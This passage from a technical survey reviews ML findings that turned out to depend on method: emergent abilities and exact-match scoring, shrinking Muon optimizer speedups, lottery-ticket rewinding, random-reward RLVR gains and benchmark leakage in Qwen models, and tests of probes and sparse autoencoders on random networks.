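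| Accuracy per token, p | Exact match, p^10 | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 50% to 70% barely changes exact match, while raising it from 80% to 99% seems to create a new ability. A small test set exaggerates the effect, because with 100 questions, a model at p = 60% has a 55% chance of scoring exactly zero.

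Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, and found that performance then improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, small models also scored above zero on exact match. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a suitable metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a multiple-choice score that counts only the top answer. Jeffares and van der Schaar compare this argument to the one about grokking and the choice of metric.

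The calculation assumes independent errors. If a model tended to get either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match would be close to p and would rise smoothly too. The assumption is doubtful for addition, where a mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong.

In their original paper, Wei and colleagues had already noted that the probability of the correct answer improved before accuracy did. But they thought the scoring rule was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks with short answers, where multiplying token probabilities cannot explain them. Counting only the top answer can still produce a jump on these tasks, since a small rise in the probability of the correct option may be enough to put it first.

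Exact match may still be the right measure of usefulness, since a user who needs the sum of two numbers has little use for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. A jump in usefulness matters for planning and safety testing, but it is weak evidence that larger models use a new mechanism, because smooth changes inside the model could also produce it.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes throughout training. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. Models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, so the abrupt change depended on loss rather than on size alone, and a smaller model could cross the threshold after training on more data.

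Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that the random seed can also produce jumps in performance. They trained many small transformers that differed only in their seed, on synthetic tasks that required generalizing to longer inputs. At some sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. Depending on the seed used at each size, the same experiment could show steady improvement or a breakthrough.

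Suppose successful runs score 100%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four model sizes. Over many seeds, the average score rises gradually with the chance of success, but the median jumps from 0% to 100% between the second and third sizes. A lab that trains one model per size will see a jump at the first size where its run succeeds.

This differs from the scoring argument because the abrupt difference between successful and failed runs is real, even though the odds of success change smoothly with model size. The clearest evidence comes from small models, and repeating the largest training runs with many seeds would be far too expensive. A single jump in a series of large models is therefore poor evidence of a threshold in size, even if the metric is continuous.

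### Optimizer speedups that seemed to shrink

Muon is an optimizer that treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions in which the update acts but makes its strength along each one roughly equal, so strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both become about 1. In tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Muon was among the optimizers whose speedup over a well-tuned AdamW shrank with model size, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A speedup of 1.4 times means that AdamW would need 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. They also fitted scaling laws to both optimizers and used them to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

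Tuning was least thorough for the largest models. Wen, Hall and colleagues searched for good settings on models of up to 520 million parameters and used fitted formulas to predict settings for 1.2 billion. For AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search at that size, but they did not run a full search for Muon. They had also concluded from smaller models that only Muon's learning rate needed to change with size, whereas for AdamW they adjusted the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size.

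Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested whether the settings could explain the decline. They used models of the same width and depth as those of Wen, Hall and colleagues, tuned each optimizer on the smallest model and used scaling rules to adjust the settings for the larger ones. They extended the maximal update parameterization, a set of rules derived from the study of infinitely wide networks, to set the learning rate, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, then stayed near 1.4 times AdamW's efficiency from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the same settings at every size instead, the advantage quickly disappeared.

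The difference comes from how the usual software applies weight decay. At each step it shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. AdamW's best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so the shrinkage falls too, even with a fixed coefficient. Muon's best learning rate for the hidden layers stays about the same. Tripling a model's width therefore cuts the shrinkage to about a third with AdamW but leaves it about the same with Muon, which is too much for the wider model. Comparing the two with a fixed coefficient is therefore increasingly unfair to Muon as models grow.

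Slightly worse settings can produce a large apparent effect. Qiu and colleagues note that language models' loss scales roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. By the same estimate, settings that raised Muon's loss by 1.2% would reduce a 1.4-fold compute advantage to 1.1-fold.

The two studies also differed in batch size and data. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 0.12 million tokens, compared with at least 0.4 million in the earlier work, and trained on a different collection of web text. Their best evidence is therefore a comparison within their own setup that changed only the rule for scaling the settings. When they gave Muon the rule that suits AdamW, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times. This shows that poor scaling of the settings is enough to cause a decline like the one Wen, Hall and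 colleagues saw, but not that it caused theirs.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the original team, reach a similar diagnosis in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They link the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. With normalization layers, as described earlier, the effect of each step depends on its size relative to the length of the weights. If successive updates are uncorrelated, weight decay eventually balances the growth caused by the updates, and the relative step settles at about √(2ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The relative step therefore depends as much on weight decay as on the learning rate, and for η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1 it is about 0.02.

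Their method, Hyperball, replaces this indirect control with a fixed length for each weight matrix and each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while standard Muon was only about 10% faster. In a run with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team picked the settings for both by hand. Because Hyperball changes the method, these results don't show that retuning standard Muon would recover the whole advantage. Together with Qiu and colleagues' comparison, they suggest that the apparent regime shift came largely from a confounded intervention. Some of the decline in Muon's advantage may still be real, especially beyond the sizes that anyone has tuned carefully.

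The evidence that the best optimizer changes with training length is stronger. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer they tested at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160 or more. They tuned these runs separately for each amount of data, so extrapolated settings cannot explain the reversal. Their explanation, that SOAP and Kron benefit from tracking squared gradients, is still a conjecture.

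### Lottery tickets and the starting point

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2019) proposed that a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller one that could learn the task alone. To find such a *lottery ticket*, they trained the whole network, removed the smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values. They then repeated the process on the remaining network. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 11% (0.8^10) of the original weights after ten rounds.

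Frankle and Carbin found that small image classifiers contain subnetworks with 10–20% of the weights, and sometimes fewer, that can match the full network's accuracy without more training steps. These subnetworks did worse when they started from new random weights, so their original starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

The method needed changes to work on larger networks. For VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it needed a lower learning rate or a warmup. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Frankle and other collaborators found good subnetworks only by *rewinding*, which resets the remaining weights to their values from an early training step instead of their initial values. That step often came a few percent of the way through training or earlier.

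In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found a measurable difference behind this change. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error of networks along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error stayed low along the whole line, both copies had ended up in the same connected low-error region, and the starting point was *stable* to the noise of SGD. If the error rose in the middle, the copies had ended up in different regions because of the data order.

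Pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. A small network on MNIST met this condition at initialization, but ResNet-50 on ImageNet met it only after some training. This is much better evidence for a regime shift than a difference in final accuracy would be, because the same measurement also predicted which rewinding points would work within a single network.

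It is less clear that size caused the shift. The larger networks were also trained on harder tasks and with different settings. Lower learning rates worked for VGG-19 and ResNet-18, which suggests that part of the change depends on how large the first updates are. Jeffares and van der Schaar likewise describe the search procedure as highly sensitive to hyperparameters. Separating these factors would require training networks of several sizes on the same task and retuning the learning rate for each.

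The failures also do not refute the original hypothesis as literally stated. The hypothesis is that a good subnetwork exists at initialization, and one search method could fail to find such a subnetwork even if it exists. The failures did refute the broader expectation that resetting a pruned network to its initial weights would work at any scale.

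## Reinforcement learning results that held for one model family

A finding from one model may not hold for another, even one of the same size. In 2025, researchers found that one kind of reinforcement learning improved Alibaba's Qwen models almost regardless of what it rewarded, but did little for Meta's Llama models or OLMo2.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model samples several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that earned a reward. Labs use it mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the solution or run it against tests. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns the reward rᵢ of each answer into an *advantage*,

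Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all sampled answers to that question. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. A positive advantage makes every token in an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The common explanation for the gains from RLVR is that correct feedback teaches the model to reason better. If so, wrong feedback should not help.

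### Wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
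| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

In Qwen models, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In the Llama and OLMo2 models, wrong and random rewards nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it, and OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. Correct rewards were also clearly better for Qwen on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems postdate all the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

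So most of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 did not require correct feedback. This matters because many papers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues repeated two of those methods on other model families and usually saw no gain.

Model families also differ in how well they learn from partly wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped. In a simple model of random errors, flipping a share q of the rewards shrinks the average learning signal by a factor of 1 − 2q. That leaves 20% of the signal for Qwen and 40% for Llama, so the error rate alone cannot explain why Llama did worse.

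### Amplified habits and the clipping rule

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. The model did this in 65% of them, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

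They also directly changed the habit of reasoning in code. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was given only to answers without Python. But rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot be the only habit involved. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, the shift to 95.6% code would have produced about half of the gain from random rewards, raising overall accuracy to about 59.5%.

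It is harder to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit at all, because random advantages average out to zero and the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel. Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model samples new answers. Once the probability has changed by more than, say, 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction.

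For a token with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping ignores downward pushes once the probability is below 0.4 and upward pushes once it is above 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit can apply. On average, clipping can therefore only push this token's probability up, which favors what the model was already likely to write.

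When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. They first presented clipping as a hypothesis, then as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the clipped part of the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes. Under random rewards, the rest of the update mostly cancels out over many updates, while a small bias in one direction can add up. Both teams saw large differences between unclipped runs, so a handful of runs could easily show either result.

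Chen and colleagues proposed instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate. They found that when n of G sampled answers are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an expected n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But perfect rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, so under random rewards their expected total advantage is zero. The formula can explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

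### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed a single problem exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions, were in Qwen's training data.

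Random rewards might work by making the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

This test removed the leak, but it also changed the task from varied mathematics problems to long calculations. The correct reward changed too, because exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close ones. The result fits the leak explanation, but it would also fit if Qwen's habits helped less with long calculations.

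Part of the original gain was probably an estimator artifact, caused by underestimating the starting model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, lowered the untrained model's accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the initial score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results, and argued that the papers had measured the starting models badly.

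*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo2 got worse at both. However, the paper counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include questions it had learned to answer in some other way. On LiveMathBench, Qwen improved slightly, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this gain to better formatting or abilities the model already had.

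Chen and colleagues argued against the leak explanation because random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. But they also reported that both the model's base and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, showed contamination on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have been contaminated, gained little. Their results suggest that contamination isn't enough for random rewards to help much, but they don't show that random rewards help without it.

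### Random rewards on fresh problems

In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues published better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo2-7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems, whose answers the model could not have memorized. For the checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. The developers had then continued training the model on more selective data, including task-focused material. For a checkpoint only 5 billion tokens into this *mid-training*, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

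That average gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 78%. The effect also appeared and disappeared across twelve mid-training checkpoints, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeding 10 at only three. Random rewards can therefore work without leaked answers and outside the Qwen family, but not reliably.

Mao and colleagues also trained the two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint improved more whichever checkpoint had written the answers, with average gains of 4.5 points versus 0.6 in one case and 13.7 versus 2.9 in the other. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of rewarded correct answers, so that number cannot explain the difference.

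In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Since random tokens contain no mathematics, the training must have made existing skills easier to use. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers. The mid-training data may also have contained many problems of the same type, in which case OLMo2's response would be another effect of its training data.

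### New abilities or more reliable ones

Correct rewards could still teach something that random ones cannot. Researchers have mostly tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This example has two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
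|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve problem B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems its base model can already solve, and can even reduce the range of problems it can solve.

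With many attempts, a model can also guess the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. A stricter pass@k would count an answer only if its reasoning is correct. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models solved. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, but the samples are too small to show whether the base or trained models can solve more problems with sound reasoning.

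Later work suggests that the average combines gains on some problems with losses on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts losses on problems that the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one. At a success rate of 1%, eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable.

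Some of that movement is probably chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so retesting the same model would often move the problem to the other group. In a more convincing experiment from the same paper, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

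*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The dispute may therefore arise partly because the effect depends on the setting, since pretraining covers standard mathematics and code benchmarks well.

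In long problems, it is also hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing steps can make previously unsolvable problems solvable, because the steps' success rates multiply. If a solution has 50 independent steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Pass@256 rises from 0.4% to nearly 100%, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

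Even the same results can be read either way. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), Bangera and Gupta reported that RLVR raised the pass@1 of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly every problem before RLVR. By Yue and colleagues' criterion, however, the rise in pass@256 would count as a wider range of solvable problems.

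### Much larger training runs

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Shao and colleagues limited their claim to the scale of open-source training, and Yue and colleagues named longer training as a possible way past the limit they found. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting model at every k from 8 to 128. At k = 128 the lead was 5% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 but only 1.2% on AIME 2025, where the small range of possible answers helps both models. This result contradicts the idea that the starting model always catches up by k = 128, but it might still catch up at a larger k.

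The claim that a base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve is least plausible for tasks with hundreds of dependent steps. The base model might need more attempts than is practical to sample, so calling the ability "already present" would mean little in practice. Gains from random rewards are also a poor guide to large runs, because they varied between checkpoints of a single model.

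The need for controls does carry over. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a run with random rewards. Fresh test problems and a well-prompted starting model would address the other two confounders. A random-reward control takes about as much compute as the run it checks, so a lab would probably do it only on a smaller model, which may respond differently to random rewards.

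## Features found in random networks: tests of sparse autoencoders and probes

Interpretability researchers can test a method by applying it to a network with random weights and checking whether it still finds something. This control is similar to training with random rewards, but it usually takes far less compute. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, two of the most widely used methods, often find something even in these random networks.

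### What probes and sparse autoencoders measure

A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of a network's activations x and turns it into a probability,

p = σ(w·x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To find out whether a language model represents sentiment, a researcher collects activations for positive and negative film reviews, fits w and b to some of them and measures accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label. The usual conclusion, that the model represents the concept, goes further than that.

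A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of and labeled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It relies on the hypothesis of *superposition*, that a layer can hold more concepts than it has dimensions because each concept has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. The SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

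The encoder, with an activation function f such as ReLU, turns x into a much longer list z of *latents*, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. *TopK* SAEs, a popular variant, drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

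Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) reported latents for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Such results support the claim that latents correspond to concepts people can understand, and the much stronger claim that their directions are the units the network computes with.

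The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't directly reward finding the directions a network uses. Suppose a network represents "red" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square gives the activation (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions reconstructs the activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. If the SAE also has a third direction for red squares, (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activation with one latent of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with a "red square" latent, even though the network has no separate direction for red squares.

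The features an SAE finds also depend on how many latents it has. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in an SAE with 512 latents and three in an SAE with 4,096. The three responded mainly to letters, digits, and base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, respectively. These distinctions are real in the data, but the loss is no basis for deciding which set of features the network itself uses.

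### Comparing probes with random networks

The probe described earlier, which beat chance on a BERT with random weights, came from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper also turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher trains the same probe on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

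If 10 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. As few as 20 random networks can be enough for a significant result, because the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat chance at every layer but never significantly beat probes on the random networks, although their advantage grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The third task used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and random layers lowered this to about 38%. The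 trained model was significantly better than the random networks by its final layers.

The Pythia model's layers add some geographic information, but a comparison with chance would overstate how much, because it would also count what the embeddings already contained. The negative result for sentiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe read the average activation over a whole review. That average reveals a lot about which words the review contains, even in a random network, so the random networks were hard to beat. A label that depends on word order would be a fairer test of what BERT's layers compute.

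### Four ways for an interpretability result to fail

The random BERT shows two kinds of error, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four. *Estimation error* comes from limited data, random variation between runs or careless statistics. Testing 1,000 activations at the 5% level produces about 50 significant correlations even if none are real. Essentially the same thing happened with the dead salmon in the brain scanner.

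*Misspecification* means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. For example, a concept might be present when exactly one of two units is active. No linear probe on those units can classify all four combinations correctly, so its low accuracy would reflect the limits of linear probes more than the properties of the network.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, two units each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is yes if either unit is. One analyst credits the first unit and another credits the second, because each unit alone reproduces the output. More data of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement, but setting either unit to yes when the input is no changes the output, which shows that both units belong to the mechanism.

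In the last failure, researchers claim something other than what they measured. A probe measures whether activations predict sentiment, but papers often conclude that the network computes or uses sentiment. Comparing against random networks is a good check on such claims, and ordinary statistics can address estimation error. Neither solves non-identifiability, the main problem for the claim that SAE directions are a network's true units.

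### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-network test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several kinds of randomized copy. In some copies, all the weights were redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. Others kept the trained embeddings, and a third kind was the model before training.

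People cannot read through tens of thousands of latents, so Heap and colleagues used a common automated score for interpretability. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent based on texts that activated it. The model then used the explanation to predict whether marked words in other texts also activated the latent. More accurate predictions gave the latent a higher score.

The randomized copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized networks narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. The SAEs' reconstruction quality was often similar too. A control gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that words no longer had a consistent representation. The control's scores were close to chance, which shows that the method does not produce high scores from pure noise.

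A random network could score so well by preserving sparsity already present in its inputs. Suppose the inputs are sparse combinations of word-like directions, x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can find them again. Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues found in a toy experiment that the outputs of a random two-layer network looked about equally sparse whether its inputs were sparse or Gaussian. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

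SAE researchers were not very surprised. Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights and found many latents that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and others they could not sensibly interpret. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant quoted Leo Gao, who had led work on scaling up TopK SAEs. Gao blamed the evaluation method and offered to "strongly bet" that latents from random networks were much worse in quality. Another participant pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to score well on, because "activates on this word" explains them completely and is simple to apply.

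Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They computed the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy combined with a good interpretability score separates trained from random networks. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy.

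*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents in five models and found that single-token ones were concentrated in layer 0 and became much rarer with scale. High scores in the later layers of trained models therefore probably come mostly from other kinds of latents, even if the average score looks the same as a random network's.

The similar scores are therefore largely an estimator artifact, and Heap and colleagues state that they do not show SAEs to be failing on trained models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, proposes a different scoring method because the usual one does not separate the quality of the written explanation from that of the latent. This would remove one source of error but might not help with random networks, since a single-token latent is easy to predict with or without an explanation.

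### Recovering known features

A random transformer can test whether a high score depends on what the model learned, but not whether the SAE found the right directions. Nobody knows the right directions in a language model, so they can't be checked directly there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

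In the simpler version, where every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) among the latents.

In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly every rare feature. Missing them is a serious weakness if the feature of interest is rare, such as a tendency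 to deceive, and explained variance would not reveal the problem.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that an SAE can find the true directions when the data fit its assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to the hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on real activations TopK had no such advantage over partly random versions of itself, so they treat its success as specific to the simplified setup. The failures of the other three types may also depend on the setup, including how those SAEs were tuned.

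### Partly random SAEs on real models

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE. The *frozen decoder* variant keeps its random initial decoder directions and trains only the rest of the SAE. The *frozen encoder* variant instead keeps its random encoder weights, so these determine what each latent responds to, apart from its threshold. In the *soft-frozen decoder* variant, each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

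The comparison used several standard tests. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 0.50. Editing swaps latents between, say, Paris and Tokyo, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language people speak there. The editing score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving the others alone. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google:

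| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that partly random SAEs match trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Those figures are from the best variant for each measure, and no single variant did that well on all three.

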